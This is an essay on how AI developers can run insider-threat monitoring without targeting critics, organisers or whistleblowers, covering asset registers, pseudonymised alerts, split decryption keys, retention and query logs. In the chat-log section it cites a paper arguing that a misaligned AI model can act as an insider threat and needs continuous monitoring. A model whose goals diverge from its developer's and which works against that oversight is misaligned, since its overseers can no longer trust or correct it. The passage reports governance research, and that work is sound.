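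The first step is to make a register of assets. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, lists what a company should know about each critical asset: who has access and of what kind, how the company grants and revokes that access, and how much harm its loss would do. For an AI developer, the model weights go at the top of the register, since RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of such a company. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Chinese companies might acquire models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and hardware through insiders, among other routes. The recorder that OpenAI found in its conference room is a reason to add the rooms where people discuss these assets.

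The asset register will tend to grow because, as Gardner and colleagues observe, managers often claim that the asset they control is the most critical one in the organisation. The register should exclude the company's reputation. Once reputation counts as an asset, disclosing any embarrassing fact counts as theft, and the program may look for the employee who did it.

The list of harms should include sabotage and covert recording as well as theft. Threats of violence need a separate purpose with separate rules, because someone has to read a threatening message to judge it, but that is a poor reason to read everyone else's messages.

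The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (2023) expects an employer to use the least intrusive means of achieving its purpose and to keep only the information relevant to that purpose. This standard works well for deciding which data the program may use, even for staff whom British law does not cover. If the company can detect a theft from file-transfer logs, it does not need to search employees' messages.

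### Monitoring the weights and monitoring the staff

Nuclear facilities have faced a similar choice for decades, with higher stakes. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) reviews the uses of AI against insiders at such sites for the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. It separates systems that look for discrepancies in the records of nuclear material from systems that observe how people behave or score how trustworthy they are. The first kind can detect missing material without judging the staff.

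The comparison with model weights is imperfect because copying a file leaves the original in place, so an AI developer cannot detect theft by counting its stock at the end of the day. It has to limit copies and transfers and record each one as it happens.

This kind of monitoring can catch an employee who opens model weights she doesn't need for her work, moves an unusual volume of data or uses a colleague's credentials. It works the same way whether the thief is content or angry. But it will miss an engineer who memorises a training method and explains it to a rival, or photographs a screen. It can also miss a patient thief whose authorised work gives him a reason to handle the files every day.

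Past cases give some idea of the size of that gap. Gardner and colleagues found that insiders most often got information out by email (141 incidents), removable media (90), paper (80), the web (61) and speech (42). Email, removable media and the web, which can all leave a trace in transfer logs, account for 292 of those 414 uses, or about 70 percent. The true share for AI secrets is probably lower, because thieves who leave a trace are more likely to be caught and so counted, and because many of an AI developer's secrets are short enough to pass on in conversation.

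Monitoring people could in principle reveal some planned thefts before any file has moved. For example, an investigator who reads employees' messages may find an offer to a competitor. But the messages will reveal nothing about an employee who steals for money, likes his manager and makes his arrangements on a private phone.

Companies can also watch for events in a person's employment, which don't reveal their opinions. In Gardner and colleagues' collection of cases, the most common sources of stress around an incident were termination (375 cases) and resignation (245). They recorded disgruntlement in 57. A program that reviews every departing employee's file transfers for a fixed period would therefore use a much more common feature of past cases than disgruntlement. Critics also resign and get fired, so the review must be the same for everyone who leaves and should cover only file transfers.

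### Disgruntlement as a warning sign

Many guides nonetheless tell employers to pay attention to attitudes. *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014), from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), lists circumstances that may make an employee more vulnerable to becoming involved in an insider act, including "disillusionment or dissent", friction with colleagues, conflicts of interest such as ethical concerns, and approaches by journalists. Gardner and colleagues advise employers to monitor anyone with an "impending or ongoing personnel issue" more closely, within the limits of law and policy, and suggest that email logs can give insight into "concerning personality traits".

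Companies have taken up the approach. *Insider Risk Policy* (2026), from the cybersecurity firm Trellix, groups risk indicators into seven categories: technical activity, security and compliance, performance and career events, finances, alcohol and drugs, personal conduct, and criminal conduct. MeriTalk reports that the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is combining AI with structured human judgement to identify risky insiders earlier, while keeping a person in the loop.

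These indicators have a basis in evidence. In a study that NPSA cites, employees who had joined with no malicious intent committed three-quarters of the insider acts. Screening at hiring would have missed them, so a company has reason to notice when somebody changes. Gardner and colleagues also found that a sense of injustice led to disgruntlement in many of the cases they analysed, and that many of those insiders went on to sabotage systems or steal information.

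One of their cases looks like what a security chief fears from an unhappy engineer. A software developer learned that her employer planned to outsource her project, demote her and cut her pay. She filed a grievance, which the employer denied. Before resigning, she copied the source code for a safety-related system in daily use, encrypted the copy and deleted the original from her laptop. No other copy was known to exist, and she refused to give up the key for nine months. She received a year in prison.

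Yet Gardner and colleagues conclude from this case that the employer should have required developers to deposit their source code with someone else. That rule does not depend on the developer's mood, and it would also have protected the code from a disk failure.

The larger problem with the evidence is that it comes from people who did something wrong. To know whether disgruntlement distinguishes thieves from honest staff, a researcher also has to know how many honest staff are disgruntled, and court cases don't include that number. Gardner and colleagues make this comparison for arrest records. About 30 percent of the insiders who sabotaged computer systems had been arrested before, but about 30 percent of all American adults have been arrested by the age of 23. They conclude that using arrest data is "legally and scientifically questionable". They do not make the same comparison for disgruntlement,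 which is probably also common among honest staff at large companies.

NPSA concedes that no single indicator is likely to identify an insider reliably. It tells employers to look for clusters, while remembering that a cluster may have an innocent explanation. Clusters would help if the indicators were independent, but in a critic they occur together. A researcher who believes her company is about to release a dangerous model, and acts on that belief, meets four of the criteria: she has ethical concerns, dissents, gets on badly with the colleagues who disagree, and sooner or later hears from a journalist.

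The advice on grievances is also self-defeating. According to both guides, employees need a working way to raise complaints, because people who can air a grievance are less likely to turn to theft or sabotage. But an open grievance is an ongoing personnel issue, so an employer who follows Gardner and colleagues exactly would respond to a complaint by monitoring the person who made it. Their rule against monitoring someone "simply because" he or she made a protected disclosure offers little protection, because the employer can always cite the personnel issue instead.

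A better use of the research is to treat unhappiness as a matter for managers. A manager who notices that an engineer is miserable can talk to her, fix what is fixable and offer confidential counselling without telling the insider-threat program.

Software that scores employees makes the problem worse, because the score hides which facts went into it. Baweja and colleagues accept AI as a source of information for human evaluators but say nobody should use it to predict insider threats, because the events are rare, the data sparse and the false alarms damaging. They add that a judgement of overall trustworthiness is subjective, which makes a score hard to validate. Martin and Mercer (2025) make the more general point in *I'm Sorry Dave* that the risks from human insiders remain hard to understand after decades of work, which should lower confidence in such scores.

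### What the indicator does to the alarms

Real programs combine disgruntlement with other signals, so they flag only some critics, but the effect on critics can still be large. The rates in this example are invented, and the numbers are averages.

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff. Five are thieves, and the program has a 90 percent chance of flagging each one. Another 200 are internal critics who have stolen nothing. The program flags 5 percent of these critics because it treats disgruntlement and conflict with managers as warning signs. It flags 1 percent of the remaining 4,795 staff.

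| Group | Staff | Alarms with the indicator | Alarms without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Critics | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 4,795 | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 5,000 | about 62 | about 54 |

Critics make up 4 percent of the staff, but with the indicator they account for 16 percent of the alarms. An investigator who works through the list of alarms will open the files of more than twice as many critics as thieves. If the company drops the indicator and critics trigger alarms at the same rate as everyone else, their share of the alarms falls to about 4 percent. In a year with no thieves, the program with the indicator still produces about 58 alarms, 10 of them for critics.

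The risk of an alarm also grows over time. If the rates apply to each year separately, a critic who stays for five years has a 23 percent chance of at least one alarm, compared with 5 percent for a colleague who keeps quiet, and people notice this difference even without statistics.

The last column of the table optimistically assumes that dropping the indicator does not reduce detection. Some thieves are disgruntled, and a program that ignores this may miss a few. Suppose the detection rate falls from 90 to 80 percent. The program then catches four thieves out of five on average instead of four and a half, but thieves still make up a slightly larger share of the alarms than before, because there are fewer false alarms. That share would drop below its original level only if the detection rate fell below about 78 percent.

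A company that stops looking for signs of disgruntlement can make up for the lost detection by putting the same effort into tighter limits on copying or a lower threshold for alerts about the weights. These measures work against every thief, disgruntled or not. The company would also keep the benefit of hearing from its critics, who sometimes report that the weights are badly guarded. Without such alternatives, a security chief could make a serious argument that accuracy is the wrong measure, because one stolen set of weights might do more harm than any number of needless inquiries, and missing half a thief on average is a lot to accept for sparing eight critics an inquiry.

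### Leaks to the press

A purpose statement that covers theft must also cover how the program responds when confidential information appears in the press. One option is to investigate every leak of confidential information. Staff have signed confidentiality agreements, and NPSA counts unauthorised disclosure among the more common insider acts. A company that ignores small leaks may also find it harder to be strict about large ones. The opposite option is to forbid all leak investigations, which protects critics best but would prevent the program from investigating even if a newspaper published a confidential training method.

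What the program may look for should depend on what was published. Before anyone searches anything, a person with no stake in the story should read it and record which registered asset, if any, it reveals. If the story exposes weights or technical secrets, the program may check who had access to that material. If it describes a quarrel on the board, a suppressed test result or an executive's behaviour, the program has no role. The company can still question people or go to court, but it may not use monitoring data for either.

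An article about a safety failure might also explain, in two paragraphs, how the company trained the model. The search for the source should then cover only the documents containing that technical detail and their access logs. It should not extend to everyone who knew about the failure, and investigators should not narrow the list of possible sources by asking who had a motive.

This rule will sometimes protect a leaker whom the company has good reason to be angry with. Someone who reveals a merger or the date of a product launch can do real damage without exposing a technical secret. A company that wants to trace such leaks should state that purpose openly and set specific limits for it, so that employees and the board can judge it. It should not run the search under a policy written to stop spies.

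### Staff organising and contact with regulators

The case for monitoring employees who discuss pay, draft an open letter or plan a walkout is that organised groups can also take secrets. Gardner and colleagues describe a group of bank employees who resigned together after layoffs, having first copied material from the customer database. Six months earlier, one of them and a former co-worker had planned to form a new company, and they held meetings with the colleagues they hoped to hire.

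An investigator reading those employees' messages might have caught them early, and so might an alert on the copying. The alert would not have flagged employees who met only to complain about the layoffs. Gardner and colleagues recommend closer auditing of sensitive files, among other measures. American labour law also protects many private-sector employees who act together over pay and conditions, so a company has a legal reason not to monitor that activity. The purpose statement should exclude organising altogether, and the program should rely on file alerts to detect theft.

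Contact with a regulator calls for an even firmer exclusion, because the company may have a financial reason to look for it. The US Justice Department rewards people who report certain corporate misconduct, but only for information it does not already have. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a note to companies from the law firm Debevoise, says this makes employees more likely to go to the department before telling their employer. A company may still receive lenient treatment if it discloses the misconduct itself after the whistleblower has reported it. An executive who learns of the report early has more time to prepare that disclosure, and the monitoring program is the obvious place to ask whether anyone has reported.

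Some security staff will want an exception that lets the program look for employees who send trade secrets to a regulator. The worry is reasonable, since a government inbox can be hacked and an employee can send more than the complaint requires. The worst case is the loss of model weights, and a technical limit on moving them deals with that whoever the recipient is, without anyone reading the message. The company should accept the risk for ordinary documents, because a regulator that may see only what the company has approved can do little to oversee it.

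The exclusion should list recipients (regulators, legislators, inspectors and employees' own lawyers) and not depend on whether the law protects the particular report. The Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* argues that AI employees fall into a gap in existing whistleblower law, and supports Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act to close it. If the policy exempts only "legally protected" disclosures, a lawyer has to read each one to find out whether it qualifies.

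### Chats with internal AI tools

AI chat logs are the hardest of these records to fit into a purpose statement, because the company has a separate, legitimate reason to keep them, which is to supervise its own AI models. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a model whose goals differ from its developer's intentions can pose the same kind of risk as a human insider, and that governments should adapt continuous monitoring to the models they deploy. An AI developer that supervises its models has to record what they do, and often what people asked them to do, so the logs also show what employees were thinking.

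A company could delete the logs within days. Employees would be safer, but the company would lose evidence about its models and, in a case like that of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused over the recorder, evidence about a person. Giving the insider-threat program unlimited access to the logs would give investigators the best chance of spotting a plan early, but every employee would learn not to type their worries into the chat window.

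It is better to keep logs of employees' use of AI tools for supervising the models, and to block searches by employee name. Engineers checking a model's behaviour almost never need names. The insider-threat program may receive an automatic alert when someone asks a tool to fetch weights, credentials or another registered asset they have no permission to use. Questions about executives, safety tests or reporting channels should not trigger an alert. Once independent evidence, such as a recorder found behind a television, points to one person, investigators may read that person's chats from the relevant dates.

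This would probably not have flagged Alfozan's alleged questions about meeting rooms and executives' movements before OpenAI found the device. That is a drawback, but the company could reduce it by blocking the tool from giving executives' travel plans to people who do not need them.

Two further uses need an explicit ban. Nobody should ask an AI tool which employees seem disloyal, unhappy or likely to leak, since the answer would amount to a trustworthiness score. The program should also have no special access to chats that employees or their families have on the company's public products. They are customers there, and the company should need the same grounds to read their chats as it would for any other customer's.

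### A model clause and the signs of drift

A company could adapt the following text, attaching its own register of assets.

> The insider-threat program exists to prevent, detect and investigate the unauthorised copying, alteration, destruction or transfer of the assets in the attached register, and covert recording in the rooms it lists. Harm to the company's reputation is not a ground for using monitoring data. The program may routinely collect access and transfer records for registered assets. It may open a person's messages, AI chats or device only when such a record, physical evidence or a first-hand report of a specific act connects that person to an act the program exists to prevent, and the search may cover only the dates and files that the evidence concerns. Nobody may use monitoring data to find out who criticises the company, who takes part in organising, or who has contacted a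 regulator, legislator, inspector, lawyer or journalist, or to rate a person's loyalty, mood or likelihood of future wrongdoing. The only exception to these bans is that the program may trace a publication if a person with no stake in it has first recorded which registered asset it reveals, and the search may cover only access to that asset. When the company adds an asset, data source or use, the change applies only to data it collects after telling staff.

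Paragraph 2 is the most important, and an executive who wants a search will target it. The words "a specific act" are meant to stop a manager from opening an inquiry by reporting that someone has a bad attitude, but they cannot stop a manager who invents an act. Paragraph 5 will annoy security teams, who like to search old data with new methods, but without it the company could collect data for one purpose and announce a different one a year later.

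A purpose can drift while the text stays the same, usually through small decisions that each seemed reasonable. Several changes should make a board or an employee representative suspicious:

- Searches begin with a person's name more often than with an event involving an asset.
- The register acquires entries such as "strategy", "culture" or "executive communications".
- The program opens leak inquiries after embarrassing stories and ignores flattering ones that reveal just as much.
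- A software update switches on a supplier's indicators for mood or "flight risk", and nobody checks them against the purpose statement.
- Investigators close many cases with no finding of theft but pass the file to human resources.
- Employees start taking ordinary disagreements to their private phones.

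## Restricting who can see monitoring data and name an employee

An investigator who can open any employee's messages can ignore the purpose statement, and nobody may notice. A company therefore has to limit access to monitoring data as well as write rules for its use. It can start by keeping names out of the program's routine work. The software replaces each name with a pseudonym, such as "user 4417". Investigators learn which employee the pseudonym refers to, a step called re-identification, only when people outside their team agree that they have good grounds.

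The idea comes from research on detecting network intrusions. Flegel, Raabe and Wacker (2009), in *Technischer Datenschutz für IDS und FDS durch Pseudonymisierung*, recommended pseudonymising personal data in company systems that detect intrusions and fraud. In their view, storing this data requires a difficult balance between security and protecting staff from improper monitoring of their performance and conduct.

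### From an alert to a named case

A company could divide the work into eight steps, each of which requires some evidence before the next can begin.

| Step | Who acts | What the next step requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous alert | Monitoring software | An event involving a registered asset matches a written rule |
| Triage | A security analyst who sees no names | No permitted job, approved request or technical fault explains the event |
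| Written grounds | The same analyst | A page stating the asset, the suspected act, the evidence, and the records and dates to search |
| Approval | A company lawyer and an independent key holder | Both agree that the page describes a specific act and that a narrower search would not settle the matter |
| Re-identification | The key holders | The code matches one person, and the investigator has no personal stake in the case |
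| Limited search | An investigator other than the analyst | The approved records confirm the suspicion or fail to |
| Closure | The investigator and the lawyer | A signed finding, including anything in the employee's favour |
| Deletion | A records officer outside the security team | The retention period has ended and no legal dispute requires the records |

Most alerts should end without anyone learning the employee's name. Suppose the software reports that at 2:10 on a Sunday morning, user 4417 copied 300 gigabytes from a store of model weights to a machine not on the approved list. The analyst looks for a scheduled job that would explain the copy and asks the infrastructure team about the machine. If it is a new server that somebody forgot to register, she closes the alert and nobody learns who user 4417 is.

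If the analyst finds no explanation, she writes down her grounds and requests the activity on both machines from Friday to Sunday. She does not request messages, because nothing suggests they would help. The lawyer and the key holder review her request without knowing the employee's name, so they cannot be harder on a troublesome researcher or easier on a friend. If they approve it, a different investigator runs the search, because the analyst is already committed to a suspicion. If the search shows that the files were then moved to a personal account, the investigator may ask for a second approval to read messages from those days.

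Pseudonyms cannot help when a case starts with a name, as when a colleague reports seeing someone photograph a screen. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic will also start with a name. The company should still require written grounds and approval. It can also have an analyst count how many accounts did the same thing in the same period before anyone opens the employee's records. If a manager complains that an employee sent work files to a private address, and 60 other people did so that month, the approvers should ask why the manager wants to search only that employee's records.

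A dispute at OpenAI shows why investigators should write down their grounds before they search. In September 2026 the company's security team called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, suspecting that they had told an outside researcher about the designs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI dismissed them a week later, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The three deny sharing confidential information and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled.

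OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found more than the researchers' open letter described, and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

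Nobody outside the company can settle this from the published accounts, but the reasons the researchers report are not all about a leak. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI replied that it had not approved Signal, but that this was not the only reason. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. If investigators don't record their grounds before the interviews, they can end an inquiry with whatever breach they happen to find. A dated page of those grounds would let a reviewer check which disclosure they suspected and whether they found it.

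Asking someone to unlock a personal phone should need the same approval as searching company messages. A phone holds far more private material than a work account, and an employee whose job is at stake can hardly refuse.

### Findings for managers, raw data for investigators

Separation of duties means that nobody can carry out a whole sensitive task alone. In the procedure above, the analyst can raise a suspicion but cannot learn the employee's name. The key holders can release the name but cannot search that person's records, and the investigator can search the records but does not choose the target. Executives, line managers and personnel staff take no part until the case closes, when those who have to act on it receive the finding.

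Managers who are given raw data tend to use it. *A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme* (Aßmuth, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) cites the €35.3 million fine that the Hamburg data protection authority imposed on the clothing retailer H&M in 2020 over its records on employees. Supervisors had picked up details of illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs in ordinary conversations, and some had written them down. Up to 50 other managers could read parts of these notes. The practice came to light only when a configuration error made the files accessible to the whole company.

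Some official guidance advises pooling information instead. A version of the US government's insider-threat control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *PM-12 Insider Threat Program*, calls for the program to receive information from all offices, including human resources, legal, physical security and law enforcement. The SL5 draft's version drops the word "all" and adds the warning about the privacy of personnel records, but keeps central collection and analysis. Thiergart and colleagues also want security, legal and personnel staff to coordinate.

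This advice has a sound basis. A large download or a resignation means little on its own, but a large download the night before someone resigns deserves a closer look. If only the security team knows about the download and only the personnel office knows about the resignation, nobody will connect them.

The program can make that connection without opening a personnel file. The analyst asks whether user 4417 has given notice in the past 30 days, and an automatic lookup returns yes or no. She does not learn the employee's name, and the personnel office does not learn that an alert exists. The same lookup can show whether the person was on leave, had permission to travel or had recently changed teams. It excludes grievances, performance reviews and managers' impressions. The company will occasionally miss a useful hunch, but a manager who has seen a specific act can still report it.

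Information that leaves the monitoring program needs similar limits. If an engineer did copy registered files, the personnel office needs enough to decide fairly: the date, the files, the log entries that prove it and any innocent explanation the investigator considered. The engineer has to see the same evidence so she can answer it. The office does not need the rest of her mailbox. The chief executive may need to know within minutes that model weights have left the company, but the security team can tell him what was lost and how it is responding without naming anyone it suspects.

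A lawyer defending the company against an employee's complaint should also not approve searches of that employee's records. Since the approvers don't know the name in advance, the key holders should check for this conflict at re-identification, before they pass the name on.

### Splitting the key to the names

A company can enforce the approval step with encryption, so that an executive cannot order the security team to skip it. Aßmuth and colleagues designed such a scheme for records of who logged in to which machine and when. Each machine encrypts its records with a public key, but only a private key can decrypt them, and the company divides that private key among several groups. In the researchers' example, the employer, the works council that represents the staff, and law enforcement must all contribute their parts.

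Several people in each group hold pieces of the group's part, and an agreed number of them can supply it together. A single holder might be ill, on leave or on another shift when an incident happens, or might lose the part or give it up under threat or for a bribe.

The pieces come from a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out the secret together.

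The following example uses arithmetic modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The secret is 42, and a computer has picked a slope of 15 at random. Each holder's share is 42 plus 15 times the holder's number:

- Holder 1 receives 42 + 15 × 1 = 57.
- Holder 2 receives 42 + 15 × 2 = 72.
- Holder 3 receives 42 + 15 × 3 = 87.

Holders 1 and 2 subtract their shares to find the line's slope, 72 − 57 = 15. They then take one step back along the line from holder 1's share to get the secret, 57 − 15 = 42.

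Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. He knows that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 97, but the slope could be anything from 0 to 96. If the slope were 64, the secret would be 90, because 90 + 64 = 154 and 154 − 97 = 57. Every other possible secret fits some slope in the same way. A real system uses numbers far too large to guess.

The arithmetic does not ensure that the right people hold the shares. Suppose holder 1 is the head of security, holder 2 is the general counsel and holder 3 is a reviewer outside the company. The first two report to the chief executive. If he wants a name, he can tell them to combine 57 and 72 to recover 42. The outside reviewer isn't needed and may never hear about it, yet the company could truthfully announce that an outsider holds one of the three shares.

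The outside share therefore has to be mandatory, as in a variant described by Aßmuth and colleagues. The company first divides the secret into two parts that add up to it, subtracting 97 if the sum is 97 or more. If the secret is 42, the outside reviewer could hold 60 and the insiders 79, since 60 + 79 = 139 and 139 − 97 = 42. The company then splits only the 79 among the insiders by Shamir's method. Even if all the insiders cooperate, they can recover only the 79, and the secret could still be any of the 97 possible numbers. The outside reviewer cannot open a record alone either. An outsider who hears that a company splits its keys should ask which combinations of holders are enough to open a record. The company also has to appoint an outside reviewer who does not depend on its management.

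Even when a private key is well divided among several holders, if they assemble it to read one record, whoever has the assembled key can read all the others. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder use their share to do part of the decryption of a single record. A computer then combines the results, so the complete key never exists in one place.

An administrator may also have standing permission to export mailboxes. Encrypting the alerts does not protect the mail server, so that administrator could read an employee's email without the key holders. The company has to remove the permission or put exports behind the same key.

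Pseudonyms also protect people poorly in small groups. If only four people can copy the weights and three of them were on holiday, the analyst knows who user 4417 is. The staff at an AI developer who work most closely with the weights will often be in such small groups, so the limits on what an investigator may search afterwards matter more for them than the pseudonym.

Some researchers would keep an employee's name hidden until there is enough evidence to justify revealing it. In *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection*, Biskup and Flegel tied re-identification to a threshold built into the system because they did not want it to depend on mechanisms that potential adversaries control. In one design of this type, each suspicious event releases a share of the person's identity, and an analyst can recover the name only once enough shares accumulate, not after one trivial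 event.

But whoever decides which events count also decides who gets named. If arguing with a manager released a share, critics would reach the threshold sooner than their colleagues. A company could sensibly bar analysts from approaching the key holders until an employee reaches such a threshold, but the holders should still decide whether to name the employee.

### Limits on AI search tools

According to The Decoder, OpenAI uses a tool to trace leaks. A company with such a tool could easily skip this procedure, because its security team can go from a news article to a list of possible sources with one query, without anyone having to write down grounds first.

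Letting a language model judge staff adds another problem, because it may treat dissatisfaction or a visit to a site like WikiLeaks as evidence of malice. *Audit-LLM* (2024) proposes using several language models together to find insider threats in activity logs, and includes sample assessments. In one, a user logs in four times, which is above average, visits a page on the WikiLeaks site, and has normal drive use. The assessment is "Malicious", and the stated basis is the legitimacy of the website visit. In another, a user visits sites about keylogging (secretly recording what someone types), downloads a suspicious program and writes an email expressing dissatisfaction. The assessment is again "Malicious", partly because of the dissatisfaction.

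Even without the email, the download would have justified a closer look. The website visit alone might justify a question, but employees read WikiLeaks for many reasons, including to learn how other people exposed wrongdoing. A model that treats such a visit as evidence of guilt will do so whenever any employee makes one.

The company should let investigators ask an AI tool about assets and events. It should ban open-ended questions about people.

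| Question to the tool | Rule |
|---|---|
| Which files contain the training method in this article? | Allowed once a person with no stake in the story has recorded which registered asset it reveals |
| How many accounts opened those files in the week before publication? | Allowed, and the tool returns only a number |
| Which employees opened them? | Names only after approval |
| Who was angry about the reorganisation? | Banned |
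| Whose writing resembles the anonymous letter to the board? | Banned |
| Who is most likely to talk to a journalist? | Banned |

The tool should report any number below five as "fewer than five", because a count of one can identify a person even without a name.

The company should restrict which records the tool can reach, because investigators can get around a filter on banned questions by rewording them. An investigator barred from asking who was angry, for example, could ask for messages with strong views on the March release. To use the tool, an investigator enters an approved case number, and ordinary access controls then open only the files and dates that the approval covers. The tool cannot search anything else, however the investigator words the question. Every query also goes into the query log.

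This restriction also limits the damage if someone takes over the tool. In the summary of their report on nuclear sites, Baweja and colleagues say the risks of using AI against insider threats include misuse and a larger attack surface, meaning more places where an intruder can get in. A thief or foreign agent who gained control of a tool with access to every message could use it to find the company's secrets and its unhappy staff.

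They also expect benefits from AI, including monitoring around the clock and finding complex patterns that people would miss. A company can keep the models out of messages until a case is open and still get most of these benefits by letting them search freely through pseudonymous access and transfer logs, where a theft of weights is most likely to show up.

Investigators should treat any name that a model suggests as a lead to check against the original records. OpenAI said it had used its own product to identify the employee who planted the recorder in its conference room, according to Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser who had not seen the investigation, doubted this account in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*. He thought people had done the key work and the models had probably supported them. The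 published evidence against Alfozan includes camera footage and a bag containing his identification, which a court can examine without trusting a model.

### How long to keep the records

Old records help a company investigate a theft it discovers late, but they also help a manager looking for a pretext. The manager needs only one breach, and an employee who breaks some minor rule every two months leaves six in one year of logs and 30 in five years.

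A company could start with these periods and adjust them as it learns how long its real investigations take:

- It keeps access and transfer logs for registered assets for a year, under pseudonyms, because a careful thief may take months.
- It keeps alerts that triage has explained for 30 days, which is long enough to notice a faulty rule.
- If a case finds nothing, it deletes the copied messages and files 30 days after closure.
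- If a case ends in a finding against the employee, it keeps the supporting records until the time for an appeal or lawsuit has run out.

The query log should outlast all of these, since a reviewer may need to examine a search after the data is gone.

Deletion can conflict with security. Aßmuth and colleagues want to keep their encrypted records permanently, in a database that allows nobody to change or delete an entry, so that an intruder cannot erase the evidence of a break-in. A company that also promises deletion can use a new key each month and destroy that month's private key when the period ends. The records remain, but nobody can read them. The same approach works for case files if the company encrypts each one with a separate key.

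Lawsuits are a necessary exception. If a dismissed employee sues, the company may be legally required to preserve the records, and she may need them to prove that the search was improper. The company should move them to a separate store, which lawyers on both sides can use for that dispute but the insider-threat program cannot search.

### Emergencies and the speed of a response

Security staff have good reason to worry that approvals will slow their response to a real spy. The NIST catalogue that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce recommends requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion less likely. But it also advises organisations to consider the risk of this control when public safety depends on an immediate response.

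Stopping a theft rarely requires knowing the employee's name. The software can block user 4417's transfer, suspend the account's access to the weights and preserve the logs within seconds and without approval, whereas a human investigator would be too slow to stop the transfer. The suspension should cover only the asset involved and lapse after 24 hours unless the approvers extend it. It should also require an event involving the asset, not just the kind of risk indicator that would be enough under the SL5 draft.

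When investigators need a name at once, for example because a suspect may be on the way to the airport, it is safer to have outside holders who are easy to reach than an emergency key that insiders can use on their own. Such a key would bring back the flaw in the two-of-three scheme, because an executive could get any name by declaring an emergency. Suppose the outside body has five members on call, any two of whom can supply its share, and each has a 70 percent chance of answering within 15 minutes at night. If their chances are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least two will answer in that time, compared with 70 percent for a single holder.

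In an emergency, the holders can act on a phone call in which the investigator states the asset, the suspected act and why the request is urgent. The investigator then gets the name and 24 hours of access to specified records. She files the written grounds the next working day, and the independent reviewer examines the case within 72 hours. If the reviewer finds that no emergency existed, the company deletes what she collected and may not use it against the employee. If a program declares an emergency every week, either its ordinary procedure is flawed or its staff are declaring emergencies dishonestly.

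The Alfozan case gives some idea of how much approvals would slow an investigation. Someone installed the recorder on or about September 28 and OpenAI found it on September 30, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On October 5 Alfozan came in and looked behind the television, and later that day security staff opened his bag. Federal agents arrested him on October 9, nine days after OpenAI found the recorder. A four-hour approval would have taken about 2 percent of that time, and OpenAI could have installed the camera without one because the camera didn't target a named employee.

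The case also supports having an emergency procedure. The FBI says Alfozan, his wife and a third family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia via Istanbul (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). The tickets do not prove that he was fleeing, and his attorney denies any foreign subterfuge, the Los Angeles Times reports. But investigators who learn of a one-way ticket cannot wait for a committee's next scheduled meeting.

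Requiring approval is riskier when investigators want to watch a suspected spy quietly for weeks, because everyone who knows about the case could reveal it. In this procedure, the approvers see a page about "user 4417" and need not learn who that is, so they can reveal less than the executives, personnel staff and lawyers who would hear about the case in a program that pools its information. The spy could be one of the approvers and recognise his own conduct on the page. Rotating the duty makes it harder for him to count on seeing the page, and the automatic limits on copying model weights also apply to him.

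## Logging and auditing the people who do the monitoring

An investigator approved to read three days of transfer records might read three weeks of messages instead. The key holders would not know, because their role ends once they release the name. To catch this, a company needs a query log that records every search program staff make in monitoring data, including the searcher, the target and the reason. Someone outside the security team also has to read the log.

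The FBI has kept such a log for years, and courts and auditors have published a good deal about it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so FBI staff who search the collection can read Americans' messages too.

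### What each entry should record

When FBI staff search for an American, the law requires a record of the search term, the date, the person searching and the facts that justify the search. A company should record more, because an investigator can also misuse the results of a proper search.

| Field | What the system records | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | A serial number and a time that the searcher cannot edit | Whether any entries are missing |
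| Searcher | A personal account, never a shared one | Whose searches look unusual |
| Case and approval | The case number, the approvers and the date their approval ends | Whether anyone approved this search |
| Search | The exact terms, the records and the dates | Whether the search went beyond the approval |
| Reason | Free text, written before the search runs | Whether the facts support the search |
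| Results opened | Each item, and whose it was | Whether the investigator read about people who were not the target |
| Later steps | Filters, and further searches within the results | Whether a narrow case turned into a wide one |
| Exports | Each file copied, printed or sent, and who received it | Whether raw data reached a manager |
| Refusals | Requests that the approvers rejected or narrowed | Whether the approvers ever say no |

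The FBI began requiring staff to justify each search of surveillance data for an American in 2019, but did not make them write the reason before searching until September 2023, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). At first, staff could pick a reason from a menu. In September 2021, the court that supervises the surveillance doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, and that autumn the FBI began to require free text. Staff still wrote it after the search, before opening the results, and some found workarounds that let them read the results without giving a reason.

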